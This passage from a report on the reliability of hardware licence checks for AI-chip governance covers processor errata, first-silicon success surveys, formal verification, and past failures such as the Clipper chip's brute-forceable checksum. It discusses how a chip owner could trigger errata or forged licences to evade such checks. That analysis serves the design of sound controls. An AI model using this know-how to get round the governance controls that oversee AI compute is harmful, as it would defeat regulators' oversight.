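Two *RemembERR* researchers separately labelled every erratum by its triggers, context and effects. They agreed on more than 80% of the labels at first and settled the rest over seven rounds of discussion. By their classification, 49% of the errata in the database need at least two different kinds of trigger at once, so a test that varies one condition at a time would miss them.

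The most frequent triggers were writes to the processor's configuration registers, changes in power state and power throttling. More than two-thirds of the errata occurred inside virtual machines or required system management mode, a state that firmware uses. The researchers point out that many test programmes do little testing in virtual machines. An AI chip in a data centre changes its power state constantly and may serve several virtual machines, so a governance mechanism on the chip would have to work correctly under the conditions that most often expose errors in other processors.

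An error that is rare in ordinary use may be easy to cause on purpose, as with the Pentium's division error. Someone with full control of a computer can write to its configuration registers and force it to change power state as often as they like. Errata lists could help them cause errors, because makers publish many of the triggers for software developers to avoid.

The researchers also found no suggested workaround for 35.9% of Intel's errata and 28.1% of AMD's. Many of these errata may not be serious. In the EPYC 9005 list, most errata without a workaround were faults in measurements or logs, which few users would need to work around.

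### How many errata are serious?

Sarangi and colleagues tried to separate important errors from unimportant ones. They counted an error as important if customers could run into it, unless the maker had indicated that it was no cause for concern. They also counted errors that had appeared only in contrived tests at the maker's site, if the maker planned to fix them. They concluded that about 90% of errors were important. Their figures add up to 90% for the AMD processors, but to only 83% for the Pentium 4.

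These shares are high because the criterion is easy to meet. Gwennap asked which of the Pentium's errata could affect an end user in practice and found a handful among dozens. Sarangi and colleagues noted that errata lists contain little about how often each error occurs, so the lists rarely help to determine which errata matter in practice.

Only 11% of the AMD errors and 17% of the Pentium 4 errors were in the pipeline core, the part that carries out instructions. Most of the others were in new or peripheral features, or in functions that deal with the rest of the computer. Features that were new at the time, such as multithreading and 64-bit operation, accounted for up to 37 of the Pentium 4's 109 errors. A governance mechanism would also be new in the first chips to have it, and a licence check that can stop the chip has to interact with much of the rest of the design.

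Hicks and colleagues read 301 errata for AMD processors made between 2006 and 2013 and judged 28 (9%) to be security-critical. To qualify, an error had to let unprivileged software, such as an ordinary program, read or control parts of the processor reserved for privileged software, such as the operating system. If AMD's description was unclear, they included the error only if they believed an ordinary program or a guest operating system could trigger it.

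In 18 of the 28 errors, the processor wrongly changed a privileged register or failed to change it. Hicks and colleagues classify five of these as letting a program get around a security policy, and one of those five gave the program higher privileges outright. In the other 13, the processor in effect ignored a security-related command from privileged software. One of these switched off interrupts for a virtual machine. One of the remaining 10 errors made the processor skip a "call" instruction. If software used that instruction to call a security check, the check would not run.

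The 9% figure is a reasonable first estimate of the share of processor errata that could defeat a restriction, but it may be too low for governance. Hicks and colleagues looked for errors that a program could exploit against the computer's owner. With a governance mechanism, the attacker may be the owner, who already has all the operating system's privileges. Hicks and colleagues would count an error that only privileged software can trigger as harmless, but it could still let an owner escape a licence check. However, most errors in a processor's privileged functions would have no connection to a separate licensing circuit.

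### What the lists leave out

An errata list includes only the errors that somebody has found, so more testing produces a longer list. Most of the Pentium's new errata in 1995 came from Intel's own tests with random code. Gwennap thought that few other companies tested so heavily once a product was on sale. Digital Equipment Corporation reported no functional errata for two of its processors, but Gwennap expected them to have more hidden errors than the Pentium because Digital had tested them less.

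Companies also decide what to publish and when, as Intel did with the division bug. In 1995, Cyrix published no errata lists for its processors, and IBM and Motorola published none for their PowerPC processors, although the first release of one PowerPC chip had so many bugs that computer makers delayed their announcements for months. AMD deletes errata that affected early revisions and have since been resolved, and it may delete others after reconsidering them, so its current lists understate how many errors its engineers have found.

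Errata can take months to appear in a processor's public guide. In January 2025, AMD listed six errata for the EPYC 9005 that also affect the older EPYC 9004. It added them to the 9004's public guide in November 2025, in that guide's first revision in two and a half years. AMD may have told large customers privately before then, but anyone relying on the 9004's public guide would not have known about them.

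Some entries are too vague for an outsider to judge. In eight of the EPYC 9005 errata, AMD describes the trigger as "a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions" without saying what the conditions are. This may keep attackers from learning them, but it also prevents a regulator from working out how easily an owner could create them.

These lists all describe general-purpose processors, so the counts may not apply to AI accelerators, the chips that governance proposals mainly concern. Public lists are also less necessary for accelerators. Outside developers write operating systems and compilers for general-purpose processors, so they need to know about the errors. Nvidia supplies the driver and main compiler for its own accelerators and can put workarounds there without telling anyone. According to Sarangi and colleagues, Digital once hid hardware errors in released processors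 by making its own software avoid the instruction sequences that triggered them. A short public list, or none, is therefore poor evidence that an accelerator has few errors.

### First-silicon success

An errata list usually omits defects that engineers corrected before a chip went on sale. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and testing chips, commissions a survey from Wilson Research Group that covers these earlier failures by measuring first-silicon success, which means reaching production with the first manufactured version. According to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of participants reported first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. These figures exclude FPGAs, chips whose logic the customer can rewrite after manufacture.

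The rate used to be much higher. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) put it at 33% for 2016, and Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reported 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022. The table lists these rates with the total number of participants, including FPGA engineers. The totals come from Siemens' *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* and *2026 Functional Verification Study*, and from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*.

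| Survey | Participants | First-silicon success | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,492 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 980 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 597 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 604 | 5% | Sample provider |

Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on chips other than FPGAs, so 5% represents about 16 people. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error is

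1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 320) = 0.024

or about 2.4 percentage points. If about half of the 597 participants in 2024 worked on such chips, the margin for that year is about 4 points. The rate fell by 9.4 points between the two surveys, which is too much for chance alone to be a likely explanation.

The true uncertainty is larger because the participants were not a random sample of all chip projects. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* also notes increased participation from people working on processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. If these chips are harder to get right, part of the fall is due to this change in the mix of participants, and the 5% figure is less representative of the whole industry but more representative of AI chips.

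A change in recruitment makes the 2022 and 2024 results less comparable. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that participants used to come from industry lists, including the membership of Siemens' own training site, the Verification Academy. From 2024 they came from a sample provider, which screened them for relevant experience. The 2024 report contradicts this, as it still describes recruitment from industry lists. Siemens advises caution in comparing exact values across the change, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 24% to 14.4% was real. The change cannot explain the fall from 32% to 24%, which happened before it, or the fall to 5%, which happened after it. Many participants also skipped certain questions in 2024, which could have distorted the 14.4% figure if the question about respins was one of them.

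### Why companies make respins

According to SemiWiki, the leading causes of respins in the 2022 survey were, in order, errors in logic or function, analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). Foster (2021), the Siemens scientist who writes up the results, named design errors as the main root cause of functional flaws in the 2020 survey, and added that engineers often complain of specifications that are wrong, incomplete or still changing. He repeated both points for 2022. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that by 2024 functional errors still led, but their share was stable or falling, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were growing.

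Changes to specifications could be a particular problem for governance. If legislators revise a rule while engineers are designing the chip that enforces it, the engineers have to revise the circuit too, perhaps shortly before tape-out.

Some respins are expected. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Companies that build chips for their own data centres may budget for respins from the start. A company that expects to make a second version can send the first to the factory with less checking. Part of the decline in first-silicon success may therefore come from a change in how companies choose to work, but the survey results don't show how large that part is.

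Siemens has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells verification tools. Foster discussed low first-silicon success and then recommended one of those tools, Questa One. Flaherty quoted a Siemens executive who called the drop "astonishing and shocking" while the company was promoting new tools. As precautions, Siemens had Wilson Research Group carry out the survey and said it left its sales teams' customer list out of the 2024 survey. In 2026 Siemens also declined to blame the fall on poor methods or a lack of automation, although that explanation would have helped it sell its products. Its commercial interest is more of a reason to doubt the advice it draws from the survey than to doubt the percentages.

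### Errors that reach production in FPGAs

The owner of an FPGA product can load a new design into the chip, so FPGA projects have no respins to count. According to Siemens' *Part 2*, on the 2022 results, the survey instead asks how many non-trivial bugs escaped into production. This is closer to what a regulator would want to know, because it covers errors in finished products. The share of FPGA projects with no such escape fell from 22% in 2016 to 16% in 2022. Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group FPGA functional verification trend report* found escapes in 87% of projects, leaving 13% without one, and Siemens reported a further rise in 2026.

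These rates probably overstate the risk for fixed circuits. An FPGA team can correct a mistake after release at little cost, so it has less reason to look for every error beforehand than a team about to pay for masks.

### Smaller designs did no better

In Siemens' surveys, the smallest chip designs achieved first-silicon success less often than the largest. Siemens' *Conclusion*, on the 2014 survey, reports first-silicon success for 27% of designs with fewer than 5 million logic gates and 34% of those with more than 80 million. The difference was statistically significant, and Siemens found the same pattern in 2016. A licence check would be tiny compared with the chip around it, but these results for complete chips don't support expecting fewer mistakes in a smaller design.

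Siemens attributes this to teams checking small designs less. These teams were less likely to use several standard techniques, including assertions (statements in the code that report an error if they become false) and tools that measure how much of the design the tests have exercised. They also had fewer verification engineers per designer. In the 2016 survey, projects that used more of these techniques achieved first-silicon success more often. These are correlations, and a company that invests in verification probably has other advantages, such as experienced designers.

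The contents of the large designs may explain part of this. Siemens notes that many large projects mainly assembled existing or purchased blocks, so a large design can contain less new work than its gate count suggests. Earlier users of those blocks would also have found some of the errors already. Analogue circuits might contribute too. Writing about the 2022 survey, Foster remarked that designs above a million gates were having analogue problems as well, which suggests he mainly expected them in smaller designs. A purely digital licence check would avoid those problems.

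In 2016 Siemens compared projects that followed a safety standard, such as those for aircraft or cars, with projects that did not, and found that following a standard did not bring better results. It concluded that a process adopted for safety "does not necessarily ensure quality", though it noted that safety features are often complex and add to verification work. A regulator therefore could not assume that a governance mechanism certified to such a standard was free of defects.

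The comparison by size covered whole chips from different projects. A small block inside a large AI chip would benefit from the large project's engineers and tools if the company used them on it. Its small size could then help, because the team would have fewer cases to check.

### What the figures mean for a single block

Neither the errata lists nor the survey gives the chance that one small block contains a defect. The EPYC 9005 has 45 published errata, but AMD does not say how many blocks the processor contains or how many have no errata. Dividing the errata by chip area would not help much, since Sarangi and colleagues found that errors are concentrated in certain kinds of function. The list also includes only errors that testing missed, and a new licence check might have more or fewer of those than the average block.

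First-silicon success describes the whole chip, and one bad block is enough to cause a respin. If all blocks were equally likely to fail, failed independently, and 5% of chips succeeded the first time, each block would have a 14% chance of causing a respin in a 20-block chip and a 3% chance in a 100-block chip. The survey provides no basis for preferring either number of blocks, and real blocks are neither equally likely to fail nor independent. According to Siemens's account of the 2026 results, a product can fail even when every block is correct, because of how the blocks, the software and the power supply interact.

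A low rate of first-silicon success means that checks before tape-out often miss something, but engineers catch the errors behind a respin before the chip is sold. A defect in a governance mechanism would therefore become an erratum only if both those checks and the tests on real chips missed it. That is more likely for a false permit than for a false denial. Engineers in the laboratory would immediately notice a chip that wrongly refuses to run, but one that wrongly runs looks normal unless somebody has written a test for that exact case.

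## What can formal verification prove before a chip is made, and what does it miss?

Before tape-out, engineers look for errors mainly with simulation and formal verification. Simulation runs a software model of the chip on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones, so it covers only those inputs. Formal verification can cover every input, but only for the property engineers wrote down and under the assumptions they made.

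### Why simulation cannot cover every input

A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A chip that tested a billion pairs a second would need

2¹²⁸ ÷ (10⁹ per second × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 10²² years

A million such chips working together would still need 10¹⁶ years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

Before tape-out, engineers have only a simulated chip. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, report that a full simulation of the Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. For the Pentium 4, Intel kept several thousand computers busy with simulation. Bentley (2001), in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor*, puts the total by tape-out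 at 238 billion cycles. A real chip running at 1 GHz would get through these in about four minutes. (Bentley says two, but 238 billion cycles at a billion a second take 238 seconds.)

Engineers therefore list the situations they consider interesting, generate random inputs that are likely to produce them, and measure how many the tests reach. Intel, for example, wrote more than 12,000 new tests for the Pentium 4's instruction set and found that they exercised less than 10% of the paths through its microcode. The test writers had avoided slow operations, such as handling a missing page of memory, to save simulation time. When they changed the tests to include these operations, they found several errors.

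### How the proof methods work

Many proof tools put variables on a circuit's inputs instead of 0s and 1s. If the inputs of an AND gate are *a* and *b*, its output is the formula "*a* and *b*". The tool works through the gates this way until it has a formula for each of the circuit's outputs. Each formula holds for all inputs, and the tool can compare it with a formula for the correct result.

Tools often store these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs that are identical for any two circuits with the same function. Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, explains that BDDs for addition and comparison stay small, but those for multiplication grow exponentially with the length of the numbers and become impractical much beyond 16 bits. Division has a similar problem. *Divider verification using symbolic computer algebra* (2023) reports that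 SAT solvers, which search for inputs that make a formula true, also fail on wide multipliers and dividers. Newer algebraic methods can handle large multipliers.

The table compares the main proof methods.

| Method | What engineers supply | What they get back | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | Two descriptions of one circuit, such as RTL and gates | A match for every input, or an input where they differ | Wide multipliers and dividers, and descriptions with very different structures |
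| Bounded model checking | RTL, a property and a number of cycles | A failing sequence, or proof that none exists within that number | Each extra cycle makes the problem larger |
| Unbounded model checking | RTL and a property, often with supporting facts | A failing sequence, or proof for runs of any length | The number of possible states |
| Theorem proving | A logical model of the design, a specification and the main steps of a proof | A proof that software has checked | Expert time |

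Chipmakers use equivalence checking to confirm that translating a design, such as from RTL to gates, has not changed its behavior. It cannot reveal an error that is in both the original and the translation.

Model checking is used to determine whether any sequence of inputs can break a property. Suppose a 40-bit licence counter starts at its maximum and decreases by one each cycle, but a design defect makes it wrap around from zero to the maximum. The error appears after about a trillion cycles, so a bounded check of the first 100 would finish without finding it.

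An unbounded proof can use induction instead of following all those cycles. The tool checks that the property holds at the start and that, from any state where it holds, one more cycle cannot break it. For the counter, those states include zero, so the tool finds the error at once. But they may also include states the real circuit can never enter, which causes false alarms. Engineers exclude such states by proving supporting facts called invariants. Kaivola and colleagues needed about 800 invariants for one part of the Core i7.

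In theorem proving, a person works out the argument and a program checks every step. This can verify arithmetic that automatic tools cannot handle, but an attempt may fail even if the design is correct, because the proof needs another step. Reid, Chen and colleagues preferred more automatic methods in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (2016) because it is hard to hire enough experts.

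Companies also combine the methods. *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier* (Kaivola and Narasimhan) describes a proof that used theorem proving and model checking with BDDs. *Formal Verification of Arithmetic RTL* (Russinoff, 2020) describes a method for verifying arithmetic circuits at Intel and Arm. An engineer writes a shorter model of the circuit in a form of C++, and equivalence checking confirms that the model matches the RTL. Software then translates the model for the theorem prover ACL2, which the engineer uses to prove that the model meets the specification.

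### Checking the Pentium's division table

Bryant used the Pentium's division defect to show what a proof could have caught. As before, *p* is the partial remainder, *d* the divisor and *q* the digit from the table. The remainder must stay within 8/3 of the divisor in either direction, so each step must satisfy this property:

if −8*d*/3 ≤ *p* ≤ 8*d*/3, then −8*d*/3 ≤ 4 × (*p* − *q* × *d*) ≤ 8*d*/3

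This is a proof by induction. The first remainder is within the bound because *p* starts below 2 and 8*d*/3 is at least 2.67. If no step can break the bound, it holds throughout the division, and after *n* steps the quotient found so far differs from the true quotient by at most 8/3 ÷ 4ⁿ. After the Pentium's 34 steps, that is about 9 × 10⁻²¹.

Each cell of the table must satisfy the property for every divisor and remainder that can lead to it. Each column covers a divisor range of 1/16. Each row covers a remainder range of 1/4, because the circuit drops up to 1/8 from each of the two numbers that make up the remainder. The cell that fails in Coe's example covers divisors from 1.4375 to 1.5 and remainders from 3.875 to 4.125. With his divisor of 1.4999995 and remainder of 3.9427, the next remainder must be no larger than 4.00.

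| Digit in the cell | Next remainder | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Pentium's entry) | 15.77 | No |
| 1 | 9.77 | No |
| 2 | 3.77 | Yes |

The digit 2 also works for every other permitted remainder in this cell. Remainders in the cell above start at 4, which exceeds the bound for any divisor below 1.5, so that cell can hold any digit.

Checking all 2,048 cells in this way would reject all 16 that Shirriff found wrongly set to 0, including the 11 that no division reaches. The check doesn't depend on knowing which cells are reachable, because it considers every remainder within the bound. It therefore avoids the problem Pratt identified with tests of supposedly unreachable parts.

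Bryant applied the property to a circuit of about 1,100 logic gates, based on Coe's model of the Pentium. He translated the property into a second circuit, the checker, with about 4,300 gates. The proof succeeded with a correct table and failed when he changed the five harmful entries from 2 to 0. The proof took about 10 minutes on a 1990s workstation. Bryant estimated that the work would cost no more than $20,000, though he acknowledged that an error is easier to find when you know where it is. His proof covered one step of the division and left out exponents and rounding.

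Whether a proof catches the error can depend on which version of the table engineers check. If Intel's account is right and a script dropped entries while loading a correct table into the logic array, a proof about the original table would have succeeded and missed the error. Bryant worked from a file that described the array itself, so his method would have found the error whether or not the original table was correct.

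Other experts have made similar mistakes. Bryant notes that a division table in a well-known computer architecture textbook had the same basic error as Intel's. Russinoff found an error that reviewers and later authors had missed in Kornerup's published method for designing such tables, and *Correction to the 2005 paper* (2014) corrects it. Russinoff's *Computation and Formal Verification of SRT Quotient and Square Root Digit Selection Tables* presents a program that tests any proposed table of a common type, along with a machine-checked proof that the program is correct.

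### What Intel found in the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale. Bentley reports that engineers recorded 7,855 errors before tape-out in more than a million lines of RTL, or just under eight per thousand lines. This count excludes errors in the test environments.

Simulation found 5,809 of these errors and reading the code found 1,554. Formal verification, equivalence checking and some minor methods found the other 492. By tape-out, Intel had more than 10,000 proofs, concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding because errors in those areas had reached customers before. The proofs exposed over 100 errors, and Bentley believed that about 20 of them would have escaped every other check before tape-out.

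One of the 20 made the processor round certain multiplication results wrongly. Random inputs would trigger it about once in 5 × 10²⁰ multiplications, so a finished chip doing a billion a second would take nearly 16,000 years on average to hit it. Bentley thought this error, or a similar one affecting addition, could have led to another recall like the Pentium's.

Intel also studied what caused the errors. The table lists the larger categories and some smaller ones relevant to proof. The last column is an assessment based on Bentley's descriptions, not part of Intel's study.

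| Cause | Share of errors | Could a proof catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, copying errors and other carelessness | 12.7% | Yes |
| Miscommunication between teams | 11.4% | Only if the specification's author understood correctly |
| Faulty definition of the internal design | 9.3% | Only by checking against a higher-level specification |
| A change that broke something else | 9.3% | Yes, if engineers rerun the proofs |
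| Special cases implemented wrongly | 8.0% | Yes |
| Powering down parts of the chip | 5.7% | Yes, if the model includes it |
| Wrong state after reset | 3.4% | Yes, if the proof starts from the real reset state |
| Incorrect assertions | 2.8% | The check itself is wrong |

Sarangi and colleagues counted 109 published errata for the Pentium 4 in 2005. That is about one for every 72 errors found before tape-out, or roughly 0.1 per thousand lines of code. These ratios are only a rough guide to how many errors survive, because the 109 may include errors from later versions of the chip, and neither count includes errors that Intel found and fixed between tape-out and sale.

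### Later results at Intel, AMD and Arm

Intel used formal verification as the main check on the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out calculations. Kaivola and colleagues dropped tests based on measured coverage for this part and set out to prove that more than 2,700 internal instructions worked correctly. The project took about 20 person-years, with a team similar in size to an ordinary testing team, and drew on methods and code from earlier projects.

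Three errors in the cluster reached the first silicon, the fewest for any cluster in the design, and Intel fixed them before production. The proofs missed two more that full-chip tests caught before tape-out. Of the five, three came from incorrect specifications and two from proofs that the team had not finished in time. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), comprehensive proof of these clusters has been standard in nearly all Intel Core projects over two decades.

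At AMD, engineers and academics used ACL2. Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann (1996), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Algorithm*, proved that a division method was correct, assuming that addition and multiplication were. Russinoff then studied the square root instruction of AMD's K5, and his analysis led AMD to change the processor's microcode. He later moved from algorithms to circuits. *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes how RTL for a series of commercial processors was translated automatically into ACL2's logic. His *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider* covers an integer divider that used the same family of methods as the Pentium's, from the mathematics down to the RTL. Including the RTL matters because a proof of the mathematics alone would miss coding mistakes,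 and Reid and colleagues found that most errors enter when engineers turn a design into RTL and then optimise it.

Reid and colleagues translated Arm's official instruction manuals into a form that model checkers could compare with the RTL, so that Arm could check interactions between instructions. They applied the method, ISA-Formal, to eight processors and found errors in all of them. In one error, the processor took an input from the wrong place, but only during certain sequences of at least five instructions. After engineers had written about a dozen properties, the model checker found such a sequence in two minutes.

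Another error involved an optimisation that merges two adjacent instructions. Arm had tested that the processor merged them when it should, but missed a case where it merged them when it shouldn't. Similarly, testing only that a licence check grants permission when it should could miss a case where it grants permission when it shouldn't.

### AI and proof in 2025 and 2026

Engineers are still extending the older methods. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (2025), for example, is about automating part of the ACL2 proofs for multipliers. Much of the newer research uses large language models to write the properties that a proof tool then checks.

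*From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) presents ProofLoop, an agent that turns ordinary-language specifications into assertions. Earlier systems often named the wrong signals or left out timing conditions. ProofLoop searches the design for relevant signals and structures, then writes an assertion and runs it through JasperGold, a commercial proof tool. It uses the tool's response to revise the assertion, for up to three rounds. The researchers removed parts of ProofLoop one at a time and found that its search, its use of JasperGold's structural information and its revision loop each contributed significantly. This test compared versions of one system, so it doesn't establish how far a chipmaker could rely on the assertions.

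A proof tool will reject a false assertion, but it can accept a true one that doesn't express the intended requirement. For example, a language model might write "the chip does no work during reset if the licence is invalid". The tool could prove this even if the chip runs without a licence after reset. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) provides test problems with a formal check of whether two properties are equivalent. This check can detect such a mistake, but only if somebody has already written the right property.

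Siemens' 2026 survey covered the use of AI in verification generally, and counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI. According to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants used AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The leading uses were finding the causes of failures, generating tests, and measuring what the tests had covered. Participants most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits, and trust was among the main barriers. These figures measure adoption, not how often AI produces correct proofs or prevents defects in finished chips.

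### What a completed proof leaves open

A proof can miss a bug if the specification is wrong. In the Core i7, both the RTL and the formal specification reused material from an earlier project, and both lacked a change that Intel had intended to make. The proof succeeded because the two matched, and tests of the full chip exposed the error. Specifications written by different people can be wrong too. Reid (2016) says in *Verifying against the official ARM specification* that ISA-Formal revealed errors in Arm's specification as well as in its processors.

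A specification can also be correct but incomplete. Intel's proofs checked that its execution clusters calculated the right results, but not whether they leaked secret data in the process. After the Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities drew attention to such leaks, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used the same proof technology to look for them and found potential leaks that Intel had not known about.

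Engineers usually formally verify one block at a time and make assumptions about the signals it receives. If the surrounding circuits send signals that violate those assumptions, the proof does not apply. Kaivola and colleagues converted their assumptions into automatic checks, ran the checks during simulations of the full chip, and had to correct many assumptions as a result. Simulation can expose false assumptions but cannot prove that an assumption is true.

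Two blocks can also follow their communication protocol and still produce the wrong result. This caused one of the three Core i7 errors that reached silicon. The execution cluster correctly followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong, so the processor reported the wrong type of fault for certain memory addresses. Proving that the cluster followed the protocol would not have revealed this error. Finding it would have required a proof about both clusters together or about the protocol itself.

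Bounded checks can miss bugs that appear only in longer sequences of instructions. Reid and colleagues said that ISA-Formal, as they used it, showed only that sequences up to a certain length worked. They left the floating-point and memory units to other methods, and noted that a complete proof would have to cover exception handling and instruction fetching.

Clocks and resets need explicit attention because they are easy to oversimplify in a model. To save power, the Pentium 4 stopped the clock in parts of the chip under about 350 conditions. Powering down and wrong states after reset together caused 9.1% of the errors Intel studied. Proofs can include these conditions, but that adds work. Kaivola and colleagues attribute the large number of invariants for the Core i7 to its heavy use of stopped clocks, since they could not assume that a circuit would update in every cycle.

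Analogue behaviour is harder to include, because these proofs treat every signal as 0 or 1. A hardware random number generator typically gets its randomness from electrical noise. Engineers could prove that the digital circuits pass on the generator's bits unchanged, but not that the noise is unpredictable. Showing that requires a physical model of the noise source and measurements from real chips.

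A chip can also fail for physical reasons even when its logic is correct. According to Shirriff, some of Intel's early 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. The layout left too little electrical margin, so some chips worked and others did not. Intel sold the faulty ones with the label ["16 BIT S/W ONLY"](Intel's $475 million error). A proof that the RTL was correct would not have revealed this fault, because the working and faulty chips had the same RTL.

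Proof tools and checkers may also contain errors. Bryant's checker had nearly four times as many gates as the circuit it checked, and he had no reliable way to verify it. He argued that it was still useful because it was simpler in style and independent of the original design, so the same mistake was less likely to appear in both.

### Which parts of a licence check could engineers prove today?

A licence check needs a circuit that verifies the regulator's signature, a counter for the remaining allowance, a source of nonces (numbers the chip uses only once), and a connection to the logic it switches on and off. If each licence has to contain the chip's latest nonce, an owner cannot reuse an old licence.

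The counter would be the easiest part to verify because its arithmetic is only addition, subtraction and comparison, which automatic tools handle well. Engineers could prove by induction, for runs of any length, that it never rises without a valid new licence, that it falls by the right amount whenever it receives a signal that work has been done, and that it reports when it reaches zero. They would also have to prove that the signal arrives for every piece of work, which depends on the rest of the chip, and that a reset or loss of power cannot restore a spent allowance.

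Proving a signature-verification circuit correct is harder, but probably within reach for a company with experts in theorem proving. Common signature schemes multiply numbers of 256 bits or more, far beyond what BDDs can handle directly. Engineers could instead prove the individual multiplications and then prove that the circuit combines them correctly, much as Bryant's property for one step covers a whole division. Russinoff's method has already handled 64-bit multipliers in commercial processors. Kaivola and colleagues also cite a 2008 paper by Slobodova on formally verifying hardware for AES, a standard encryption method, but AES is a different kind of calculation, so this is only weak evidence of how much effort a signature circuit would need.

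Proof would be especially valuable here because random tests are very unlikely to find a false permit. If a defect made the circuit accept one invalid signature in 2⁶⁴, a chip testing a million a second would take more than 500,000 years on average to find one that the circuit accepts. The proof would show that the circuit accepts a signature exactly when the required equation holds for the stored public key. It would not show that the stored key is the right one, because the specification could contain the same wrong key as the circuit, so somebody would have to compare the stored key with the regulator's own copy. The proof also would not show that forging a signature is infeasible, which depends on the mathematics of the scheme.

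Engineers could prove only some properties of the nonce source. They could prove that the chip replaces the nonce after accepting a licence and rejects any licence whose nonce doesn't match the current one. If the nonces come from electrical noise, engineers could not prove that the nonces are unpredictable or never repeat. A counter could supply nonces that provably do not repeat until it runs out of values, but the chip would have to store the count while the power is off. The proof would then assume that the memory physically works.

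The connection to the gated logic is the hardest part to prove for the whole chip. Proving that one circuit produces no output while its permission signal is off is easy, but the regulator needs to know that no useful calculation can happen anywhere on the chip without permission, including in test modes, during power changes and after a partial reset. Intel spent 20 person-years verifying one cluster of a processor core, and Bentley considered a proof of the whole Pentium 4 far beyond the tools of 2001. An AI chip contains many more circuits, though many of them are copies.

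Designers could make this proof easier by sending all work through a few points that the licence check controls. Engineers would then have to prove that each point stays closed without permission and that no wire or operating mode bypasses it. If they added the check to an existing chip late in the project, they would have to look for bypasses through circuits that were not designed with this proof in mind.

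## How have hardwired security mechanisms failed in the past?

A licence check would be much smaller than a processor and would mainly block what a rule forbids. Many chips already contain functions like this. Some will not start software that the maker has not signed, and in the 1990s the US government promoted a chip that would not decrypt a conversation unless the police could decrypt it too. Outsiders have examined these functions closely, often to find ways around them.

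### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for police to carry out wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how it worked. Each tamper-resistant chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of what was needed to reconstruct it. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It contained the 80-bit key for that conversation, encrypted with the sending chip's own key, along with that chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid LEAF.

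The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, gave a sample of a computer card containing a related chip to Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs. In 1994 he found that the receiving chip relied entirely on the checksum, because it didn't have the other chip's key and so could not check the rest of the LEAF. A 16-bit checksum has only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values, so a user could try random LEAFs until the chip accepted one, which was a false permit. The chips would then encrypt the conversation as usual, but the police could not recover its key.

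The government agreed with Blaze about the facts but denied that this was a flaw. NIST, the US standards agency, put the search at less than an hour in a reply reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), and wrote that the designers had fully understood such attacks from the start. Industry had first opposed any checksum, then accepted one on condition that the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The designers had also lengthened the serial number from 25 bits to 32 to leave room for several manufacturers. Keeping it at 25 would have freed seven more bits for the checksum and made the search 128 times as long, or about five days at an hour per 65,536 tries. A 32-bit checksum would have extended the search to more than seven years, but it would have needed a longer LEAF.

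The error, if it was one, was in the specification. The circuit worked as intended, and a formal proof that it matched the specification would have succeeded. NIST's defence was reasonable for telephones, since Blaze himself had written that 28 minutes was too long to wait when setting up a call. It was weaker for email, where such a delay matters less, and Blaze had tested a card meant for email. The NSA added safeguards to the production version of that card. A longer checksum would have been harder to introduce in telephones, because chips already sold would have rejected LEAFs in the new format.

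Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, reported further attacks on Clipper. Blaze does not think his finding was the reason Clipper failed. Clipper also required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and the government's database of keys would have been a tempting target.

Siemens made a different mistake in the specification of its S7-1500 industrial controllers. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, every controller contained the same cryptographic secrets, so anyone who obtained them from one device could produce altered firmware for the whole family. MITRE adds that nobody can replace a leaked secret if it is stored in unchangeable hardware. The same would apply to a regulator's public key in mask ROM. If the matching private key leaked, the chips would permanently accept forged licences,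 even though every circuit worked as designed.

### Boot code in mask ROM

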